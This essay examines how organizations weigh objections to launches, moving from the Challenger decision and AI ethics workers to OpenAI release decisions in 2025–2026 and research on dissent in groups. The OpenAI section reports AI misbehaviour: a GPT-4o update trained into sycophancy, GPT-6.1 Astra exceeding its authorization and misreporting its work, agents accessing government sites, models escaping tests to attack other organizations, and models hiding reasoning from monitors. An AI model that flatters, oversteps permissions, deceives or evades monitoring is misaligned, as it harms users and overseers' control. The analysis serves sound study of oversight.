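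In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data from 23 earlier launches to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at which Challenger launched, and at least 2% at 60°F. A University of Waterloo teaching note uses their paper to warn students against judging a trend from part of the data.

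If those estimates are right, waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk by 11 percentage points. Waiting was therefore right if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as the delay, which it obviously was. The estimates are rough, since no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of the launch temperature. They also fall well short of proving that the launch would fail, but waiting was justified without that proof.

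The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that the Challenger engineers had the data to persuade NASA, though this is clear only in hindsight. They had prepared their charts in a few hours, dividing the work and faxing the pages without reviewing them together, and NASA's managers found errors that undercut the argument. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* repeats the more common view that the engineers didn't have enough data.

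Investigators who know what caused an accident also know which of many variables to plot. In 1985, the year before the Challenger accident, an engineer looking for the cause of O-ring damage could reasonably have started with leak-check pressure instead of temperature. As technicians raised the pressure they used to check the seals for leaks, damage at the booster's nozzle joint, which was not the joint that later failed, rose from 12% of flights to 56% and then 88%.

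This defends the engineers against a charge of carelessness better than it defends how the meeting was run. Boisjoly had already named temperature as the variable that worried him, so somebody only had to ask what had happened on the other flights. An objection that looks unmeasurable may be one that nobody has analyzed, and the person raising it may not have the time or statistical training to analyze it. A manager who wants a number should help look for it and be willing to postpone the decision during the search.

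### A mistake or a calculation?

According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the commission's view was that the joints were hazardous and that managers at both organizations either knew this or ought to have. That verdict leaves open whether the managers knew of the hazard and had some reason to proceed anyway, or misjudged the evidence.

The commission leaned toward the first explanation for Thiokol, finding that the company reversed its advice "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol had reason to worry about its contract. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might hire a competitor if the company didn't fix the seals. There were also signs that people at both organizations wanted the problem officially closed. Mulloy had imposed a formal restriction on launches because of ring damage, then waived it six times in a row. Brian Russell, a Thiokol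 engineer, had asked in December 1985 to close the file on the problem while his team was still trying to solve it, and he told the commission's chairman that he did so because he "was asked to do it."

Mason testified that Marshall's harsh comments made little difference to him, and he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of engineering facts. Managers would probably say this whether or not it was true.

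Vaughan leans toward the second explanation. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) draws on interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. She concluded that the managers had broken no rules and that the disaster was a mistake. Over several years, the people responsible for the boosters had repeatedly found damage, analyzed it, judged it acceptable and flown again. Each successful flight made slightly worse damage look normal. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the launch schedule influenced what seemed reasonable to people, but they didn't consciously weigh it against the lives of the crew.

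She also found that Marshall's managers didn't know Thiokol's engineers still objected. Thiokol had muted its line during its private discussion, and when a NASA manager asked afterwards whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. NASA has since adopted formal rules for dissent. According to Vaughan, by the end of the evening all but one of Thiokol's engineers expected more damage to the rings but not a catastrophe. That is hard to reconcile with Boisjoly's July 1985 memo, which warned that a failure in one of these joints would mean "loss of human life".

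NASA's engineers had learned to trust quantitative analysis over intuition, and Vaughan thinks this was a good rule for arguments in favor of launching. But she argues that in conditions nobody had faced before, the impressions of the people closest to the hardware should have been enough to stop a launch. This makes sense because a needless delay would have done far less damage than a fatal launch.

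There is little evidence that managers in organizations in general coldly weigh the costs and benefits of misconduct. Vaughan cites Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found that they had been carefully weighed in only two. However, managers who decide to risk other people's safety have good reason not to write down their calculations.

### Ethics staff at technology companies

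Many technology companies now employ people to raise objections about fairness, privacy and other social effects of their products. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people who did this work at 19 organizations, most of them in the United States. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of them mainly current or former ethics workers at large companies. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) covers software engineers more broadly, using 115 survey responses and 21 interviews across five continents. Its sample includes people at nonprofits, contractors and firms outside the technology industry.

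If an ethics team stops a hiring tool that would have rejected disabled applicants, the company's records show a late launch and no lawsuit, just as they would if the team had raised a false alarm. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said they had no metric that captured what their work achieved. Some described it using product teams' existing measures, such as clicks or the number of customers who leave, even where these didn't fit. Others argued that fixing a problem is cheaper before launch than after. A few thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none. Ali and colleagues heard similar accounts at companies that reward frequent launches.

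Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that quantification leaves out some concerns and that, when AI ethics itself relies on scores and technical documentation, people who complain from their own experience start to look like amateurs. A wheelchair user who can't get past a delivery robot on the pavement has a legitimate complaint even if no one has counted the robots. But a company with ten thousand such complaints will still have to count something to decide which to deal with first.

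Ali and colleagues build on earlier work by Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), who trace some obstacles to three beliefs that are common in technology companies and have little to do with measurement: that technology can solve most problems, that talent rises to the top, and that the market should decide. An executive who holds the first belief may treat the objection "we shouldn't build this" as a complaint about fairness and ask for a tool that makes the product fairer, without addressing whether to build it.

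Ethics workers also lack authority. Several of Rakova's interviewees said people listened to their concerns because they were senior. One data scientist, who volunteered with an ethics team, had seen problems but said that "more senior people are making the decisions". More than half of the 26 interviewees worked on these issues alone, and 11 did so as volunteers on top of their official jobs. In Ali's interviews, product teams were usually friendly and said they were happy to help, but ethics workers had little support from company leaders. Proposals that would delay a launch were the least likely to be adopted. Widder and colleagues found that even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns.

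Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that the audited organization didn't implement. This figure doesn't show how often organizations reject recommendations, since an auditor with one rejected out of fifty would count toward the 80%. Some of the rejected recommendations were presumably bad.

Frequent reorganizations make it even harder for ethics workers to be heard, because those who rely on personal contacts lose them whenever teams change. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* gives the example of Microsoft, which laid off one of its AI ethics teams and said it had moved ethics staff into the product teams. This could help, since an ethics worker inside a product team hears about decisions earlier, but that person may then report to a manager whose success depends on launching the product.

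People who object may also put their careers at risk. Ali and colleagues found that the risk was greatest for workers from marginalized backgrounds, even though people who run ethics programs often say they want to hear about these workers' experience. In the best-known case, Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. She says Google fired her, while the company said she had resigned.

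Fear of this kind probably keeps many objections from reaching a manager. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a survey of 421 software developers, which researchers from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo analyzed. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, but most said they would ignore the problem if their work put them in a compromising position. Regret doesn't prove that a project did harm, and people don't always act as they say they would. Still, the developers weren't ethics specialists, so the survey avoids one bias of the interview studies, which mostly include people who chose to speak up.

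### Telling misjudgment from incentives

A manager who overrules an ethical objection may have underrated it because it was vague. Or she may have understood it and gone ahead anyway, because her bonus depended on it or her customer or boss required it. To prevent the first problem, a company needs better analysis and clearer ways to present unmeasured evidence, but these won't help with the second, which calls for changing the manager's rewards or having someone else make the decision.

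An organization may dismiss an ethical objection because of its incentives or because the objection is unmeasured. One way to tell which is to quantify the objection and see whether the decision changes. Facebook rejected the stronger penalty for posts that users called bad for the world even though it had data supporting the penalty, which suggests that incentives were the reason. But people can also misjudge unmeasured evidence without an incentive to do so, as in Chang and colleagues' experiments, where most participants had no stake in their choices.

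It also helps to check whether managers are as skeptical of weak evidence for a launch as they are of weak evidence against it. Thiokol's final recommendation to launch came from a handwritten page and conceded that the evidence on cold was inconclusive. Marshall's managers had spent two hours criticizing the case against launching, but they accepted this recommendation and ended the call within about fifteen minutes. This suggests that they wanted to launch, although Vaughan would answer that years of successful flights had made launching the default, so inconclusive evidence was not enough to change the decision.

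A company could also show the same evidence to someone who gains nothing from the launch, but this test works only if that person gives an opinion before anyone knows the outcome. Gene Thomas, Challenger's launch director, told the commission that he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the temperature concern, but he said this after seven people had died, when hardly anyone would have said otherwise.

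Ethics workers' accounts suggest that objections go unheeded mostly because of incentives. A product team that agrees with an objection but does nothing because of the launch date has probably understood it. Some of Rakova's interviewees got results by asking "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the American investigative news organization. The question makes the harm a risk to the company without adding evidence that the product is harmful, so managers who respond to it may have understood the objection all along. However, a manager who says "happy to help" may privately think the concern is trivial.

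A launch may also rightly go ahead over an objection, because the risk is small or the product does a lot of good. The interview studies can't rule this out because they include so little from managers. Rakova and colleagues interviewed only people involved in ethics work, whom they found through personal recommendations. Ali and colleagues spoke to four people who worked on machine learning without an ethics role. They contacted more than 150 people in all, and many declined, some because of nondisclosure agreements. People with the most serious stories may have been unable to tell them, or people with grievances may have been more willing to talk.

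Interviewing more managers would help somewhat, but Vaughan warns that people often can't name the pressures that shaped their decisions, and that they reconstruct their reasons afterwards. Records from the time of the decision are better evidence. If managers had to write down why they were overruling an objection, and what would change their minds, researchers could later compare those reasons with what the managers did when the evidence changed.

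In the Challenger case, the wish to launch probably affected how much proof the managers demanded, and a poor grasp of the data probably affected what they accepted as proof. A chart of all the earlier flights might have stopped the launch despite the pressure. Applying the usual rule that the contractor had to show its boosters were safe might also have stopped it, even without the chart.

When Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop, several groups proposed a more drastic remedy. They wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to outside investors, to be able to veto an AI system, whatever the other considerations. This would stop managers from ignoring objections they understand. But people with a veto can misjudge the evidence too. The cardiologists who objected to the placebo in CAST could have used such a veto to stop the trial.

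## Release decisions at AI companies, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, despite the unease of its expert testers. The testers had no veto, and the company gave more weight to good test results. In 2026 OpenAI held back two other products that people had objected to, but its executives also reportedly ignored a security warning.

### How the GPT-4o update learned to flatter

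OpenAI refines its chat models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

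Suppose a user writes that he is quitting his job to sell hats for dogs. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal but only 5 on user ratings, because users dislike hearing that the market is small. A flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Two changes that each raised the weight of user ratings by ten percentage points would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where each change had looked beneficial by itself.

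*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers built many versions of a ChatGPT update. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and tried them on some users in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. Daily return rate had become an important measure for the product team, although some employees had asked in 2023, when OpenAI began tracking usage closely, why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT at all.

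None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered deliberate misuse of the model. OpenAI also tested for deception, but mainly to track progress. The A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just rewarded. If, for example, 80% of flattering versions win such a test and only 40% of candid ones do, a win doubles the odds that a version is flattering. HH's popularity was therefore, if anything, a reason to take the testers more seriously.

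A small A/B test would also have missed serious harm to a few people. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test group of 100,000 people would include about 70 with such signs. If the new version raised that number to 88, the difference could easily be due to chance. In any case, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

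### Launch and rollback

Before a launch, experts at OpenAI also talk to the new model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did this with HH. A member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI rolled it out anyway on April 24 and 25.

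Users immediately complained about the model's flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle", which makes the launch harder to defend. Users would hardly have missed a subtle improvement for the week or two that managers needed to find out what was bothering the testers, so even a weak warning justified delaying the launch.

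### Two accounts of the warning

OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. OpenAI also acknowledges that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

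The difference matters because a manager can do little with the complaint that a model feels off, but can check within a day whether it flatters people, for example by describing fifty bad business ideas to the old and new versions and counting how many each one praises. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022. If OpenAI is right, the testers noticed that something was wrong but couldn't say what. If the three employees are right, OpenAI's staff had identified a problem that the company could have measured before launch, and the managers either didn't ask for a test or didn't hear the complaint in that form.

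Both accounts come from interested parties. OpenAI wrote its own within days of an embarrassing failure, although it admitted overruling the testers. The employees spoke months later, when the flattery was widely known and families had sued the company. By then, they could easily have remembered a vague worry as a precise one. Dated messages from the Slack channel would settle the question.

### Going back to a flattering version

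The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged after the HH launch that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in math, science and coding.

HH was the default for only a few days, but ChatGPT kept flattering some users through the spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some might have had a crisis anyway, and the reporters don't say which version each person was using. But if OpenAI had listened to the testers and never launched HH, its users would still have been using GG.

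The return to GG probably affected more people than the launch of HH, and in both cases measured gains outweighed a fault that nobody had measured. The decision to return to GG wasn't obviously wrong, because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, many of them presumably for math or coding, and OpenAI had no test that measured how much worse GG was than older versions. The company did speed up its work on such tests. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

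In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange", and a memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI already had some reason to be careful with that metric. In a study it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use harms anyone.

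### Adult mode

Also in October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, because the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults". He was appealing to a principle that OpenAI's staff had argued about before. Around 2020, the companion app Replika used OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Some employees thought this was too risky for vulnerable people, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content in 2021.

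OpenAI announced adult mode and a council of outside experts on mental health and technology in the same month. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the members advise the company, which remains responsible for its decisions. OpenAI said it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' well-being. Altman had already promised the feature in public, so following any advice against it would mean breaking his promise.

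Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that all eight members of the council warned against the plan. They predicted that some users would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access to the feature. One member cited people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company continued to work on the feature.

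OpenAI could measure part of the second prediction. At one point, its software for guessing users' ages misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week, so at that rate the check would let through up to 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no age check is foolproof. That is true, but OpenAI can partly choose how often this error occurs. It could treat every doubtful user as a minor, which would keep out more teenagers but also more adults until they proved their age.

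OpenAI had planned to release adult mode in December 2025. It postponed the feature to the first quarter of 2026, delayed it again in early March, and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report and puts the age-check error at about 10%, gives several causes besides the council's warning:

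- Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".
- Engineers had trouble retraining models that they had built to avoid sexual content. The retrained models also described illegal acts, and the engineers struggled to filter these out.
- Some employees doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission of benefiting humanity.
- OpenAI was cutting back on consumer projects. It shut down Sora, its video generator, in the same week and planned to move resources to robotics and software agents.

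The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. OpenAI kept developing the feature after the council's unanimous warning, so the warning wasn't enough by itself, but it may still have had an indirect effect. At least eight lawsuits already alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and an investor worried about the company's reputation would presumably take an expert's prediction of more deaths seriously. OpenAI also said it would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release the feature, a sensible response to the council's prediction.

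### GPT-6.1 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI was selling models that could carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. It released GPT-6 Astra early that month and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the new model to be much better at working without human help. On September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

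Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model went beyond what people had authorized it to do and was less truthful about what it had done. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on one evaluation of each problem. In April 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, but this time one helped to stop a launch. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) says that OpenAI's researchers had voiced concerns, so people probably objected in words as well, but this time they also had scores to cite.

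Jain said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. The two are hard to separate. Suppose an AI agent lacks a permission it needs for ten tasks out of a hundred. A cautious agent stops to ask on those ten and finishes the other 90, while a persistent agent gets around the restriction in eight of them and finishes 98. On a test that counts only finished tasks, the persistent agent scores higher because of the behavior that makes it dangerous. OpenAI could see the problem only because it also tested whether the model stayed within its instructions.

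Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that holding the model back left OpenAI without a launch just before its conference and led some users to promise to switch to Anthropic's models. He expects cynics to call the announcement a publicity stunt, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to be cautious. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, and technology executives were due at the White House the next day. The company would have struggled to explain releasing a model that was worse than the last one at following instructions. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether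 it would have stopped a launch over the same two scores without this pressure.

Jackson also cites a report from the UK's AI Security Institute on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, that model carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, although it often appeared to recognize that it was in a simulation. If OpenAI compares each model with the last, releasing a bad model will lower the standard for the next one, much as NASA came to see slightly worse O-ring damage as normal, but GPT-6.1 Astra fell short even of its predecessor.

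OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new model for the hardest projects. Customers waiting for a better Astra in October therefore got it between two and seven weeks late.

### Warnings about testing and security

The day after OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the story, which Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the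 company added no security measures in response. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organizations.

As the Times describes it, the executives' answer was about the schedule and didn't dispute the risk. This suggests that they put the release date ahead of a concern they understood, although the reporters' account of the emails may omit some of the executives' reasons. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, but this doesn't establish that either of them answered the emails.

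*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026, in Chinese) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety concern seriously and has dedicated channels for reporting them. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its research but needed to improve its safety work faster. The article also reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other computers. The two employees who had warned OpenAI were right that something could go badly wrong, but better monitoring might not have prevented it.

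In November, AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reported that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Its five sources spoke after OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room, and several former employees said they weren't surprised. People often feel this way after a security failure, and former employees who had thought the company's security was good had less reason to speak to a reporter. The long history of complaints also makes each one harder to judge, because an executive who hears every year that security is too weak, and sees no disaster, may come to treat the complaint as routine.

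A launch review would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the models attacked during testing. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to respond to the two employees' objection by delaying the tests, or at least changing how it ran them. Similarly, the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers but did not address risks that arise before release. Jain seemed to recognize this when she said in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) that development has to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

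### Fears at OpenAI and Anthropic

Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most powerful models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some want to keep the strongest models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. Their main fear is that models are learning to hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them. Several also fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety.

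The case for continuing rests partly on what these models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Such an achievement is easy to recognize, but hidden reasoning may produce no bad test result at all. If a model behaves well because it knows it is being watched, its good safety scores are weak evidence of how it will act unobserved. An employee who suspects this can't refute the scores and may have only a few odd transcripts to offer.

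These employees don't all agree, and Mills doesn't tie their fears to a particular release that executives approved or stopped. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. This comes closest to a second developer accepting a delay for safety in 2026, but Anthropic didn't say how long the delay lasted or whether anyone had objected to the original schedule.

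In August, Anthropic declined to follow OpenAI in pausing some of its work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safety guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause. Every major AI lab had recently reported security incidents, so outsiders had reason to ask for evidence that the guardrails worked.

### A worry that didn't come true

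Concerns that turned out to be unfounded are harder to find. The closest example is ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, which OpenAI demonstrated in May 2024. The voice sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious in one demonstration that the company cut the sound. Some outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when they finished. OpenAI was worried enough about emotional attachment to pay for a study with MIT, which found that using voice mode made no difference to how people fared. The concern is known to be unfounded only because of that study. Nobody is on record as having tried to stop the launch, so this isn't quite a case of managers overruling an objection.

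OpenAI may well have better examples in its files. By May 2025 it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it has described its testers' impressions of only one.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Objection | Opposing metric or pressure | Who decided | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers said it felt off; some staff reportedly discussed sycophancy | User ratings, A/B test, daily return rate | OpenAI's managers | Launched, then withdrawn within days | Strong: the company admits the main facts, though staff dispute a detail |
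| Return to GG, 2025 | Known to be sycophantic | Gains in math, science and coding | OpenAI's managers | Stayed in use for months | Fair: interviews and Altman's own remark |
| Adult mode, 2025–26 | Council predicted dependence and use by minors | A public promise, adults' freedom, pressure to grow | OpenAI's managers | Delayed, then shelved | Fair: press reports that give several causes |
| Monitoring of tests, 2026 | Two employees said it was inadequate | Release dates | Top executives | No change; models later attacked outside organizations | Fair: reporters saw the emails, but the account comes mainly from the objectors |
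| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Exceeded its authority and was less truthful | Greater persistence, planned October launch | OpenAI; Jain gave the reasons | Held back; successor released in November | Strong on the stated reasons, weak on other motives |
| Unreleased models, 2026 | Staff doubt that anyone can control them | Competition, profit, scientific results | Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic | Unresolved | Weak: anonymous fears about no particular release |
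| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Need for more security; objector unknown | The training schedule | Anthropic | Delayed | Weak: a spokesperson's brief remark |
| Voice mode, 2024 | Worry about emotional attachment | A more humanlike product | OpenAI | Launched; study found no effect | Fair on the effect, weak on whether anyone objected |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of an objection succeeding, and it was also the one in which the objectors had test scores. That fits the experiments on quantification fixation, but Facebook's engineers also had test results when they dropped the stronger penalty for harmful posts. It also helped OpenAI's researchers that their company was already in trouble over the same kind of behavior.

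Since the GPT-4o update, OpenAI has promised to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the metrics look good. Neither product it held back in 2026 tested that promise, because GPT-6.1 Astra scored badly and investors had doubts about adult mode. The harder case would be another model like HH, one that users love but that bothers a few testers for reasons they can't explain.

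## Tests of review methods

An organization can give objections more force by letting them block a launch, as OpenAI has promised to do with testers' impressions. It can also appoint someone to argue against the plan, ask the team to imagine that the plan has failed, or send the plan to a committee. Researchers have tested several of these methods since the 1980s, but they have mostly measured how people think and talk while deciding, which is much easier than measuring whether they decided well.

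### Appointing someone to disagree

In devil's advocacy, part of a group attacks the plan that the rest propose. In dialectical inquiry, part of the group draws up a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared both methods with ordinary consensus-seeking in groups of MBA students working on a business case. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions produced by both methods as better than those produced by consensus-seeking. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to work together again.

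Arguing may help groups by drawing out what their members already know. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy produced better recommendations than their average member did, while consensus groups did not. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared the methods among middle managers, so the research doesn't rely only on students.

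Neither dialectical inquiry nor devil's advocacy is clearly better. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions in the 1986 experiment, but devil's advocacy did in a study of 25 groups by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. The devil's advocacy groups in that study also took longer to finish a plan. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's advice, while the advantage of dialectical inquiry was less certain.

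Most of these experiments used written cases, so "better" means judges preferred the plan on paper. The methods also add structure to a meeting, and some of the benefit may come from the structure rather than the disagreement.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

A devil's advocate may not believe the objection they raise. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this matters. Each participant joined a discussion about how much compensation to award in a legal case. The researchers had written the other people's arguments in advance, and one person argued for a higher award than everyone else. Some participants believed that this was the person's real opinion, and others knew that the experimenter had asked the person to argue for it. The arguments were identical in both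 cases, but the devil's advocate mainly prompted participants to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

In a second experiment, Nemeth and colleagues (2001) counted and rated the solutions people came up with. Sincere dissenters prompted more and better solutions than devil's advocates, whether people knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed, or didn't know. Nemeth suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. If a company has a tester who really dislikes a product, it should invite that tester to the launch meeting rather than ask a colleague to play the part.

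Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, criticize much research on dissent for not showing whether it improves decisions. People may produce more solutions, become more open-minded or feel less confident without making better decisions, and a decision about compensation has no known right answer to judge it by. The researchers designed a task with a correct answer, in which groups of three students chose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student saw only three good and three bad points for the best candidate, but four good and two bad for each of the others, so the students could find the right answer only by telling each other what they knew.

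| Group | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All members first preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, but none preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when the dissenter was wrong, with 26% of such groups choosing correctly, compared with 7% of groups that agreed from the start. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average instead of 15, and mentioned 71% of the information instead of 54%. One of the groups that agreed from the start exchanged no information. But the difference in correct choices only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random because they had to match them by opinion. The 1985 experiment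 that introduced this kind of task found no benefit from disagreement, with 12% of divided groups and 24% of united ones choosing correctly.

The last row of the table is the most useful for a company because every fully informed group got the answer right. Giving everyone the testers' notes before a launch meeting may therefore help more than making people argue. If OpenAI's staff did discuss the GPT-4o update's sycophancy on Slack, as three employees said, then the managers needed to read that discussion more than they needed a devil's advocate. However, a group can't find the right answer by pooling information if no member has the missing piece.

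### Imagining that the plan has failed

In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the psychologist Gary Klein recommends a method meant to make it safe for people with doubts to speak. The leader tells the team to assume that the project has failed badly. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, then reads them out in turn. A developer who would feel disloyal predicting failure can raise the same doubts as part of the exercise.

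Klein cites a 1989 experiment as showing that this kind of exercise makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experimenters counted about 30% more reasons and didn't assess whether those reasons were any good.

Later tests have often measured confidence. Collins describes one by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a flu lockdown plan. Premortems reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) also found a drop in confidence when 53 students evaluated a university's response to a security breach.

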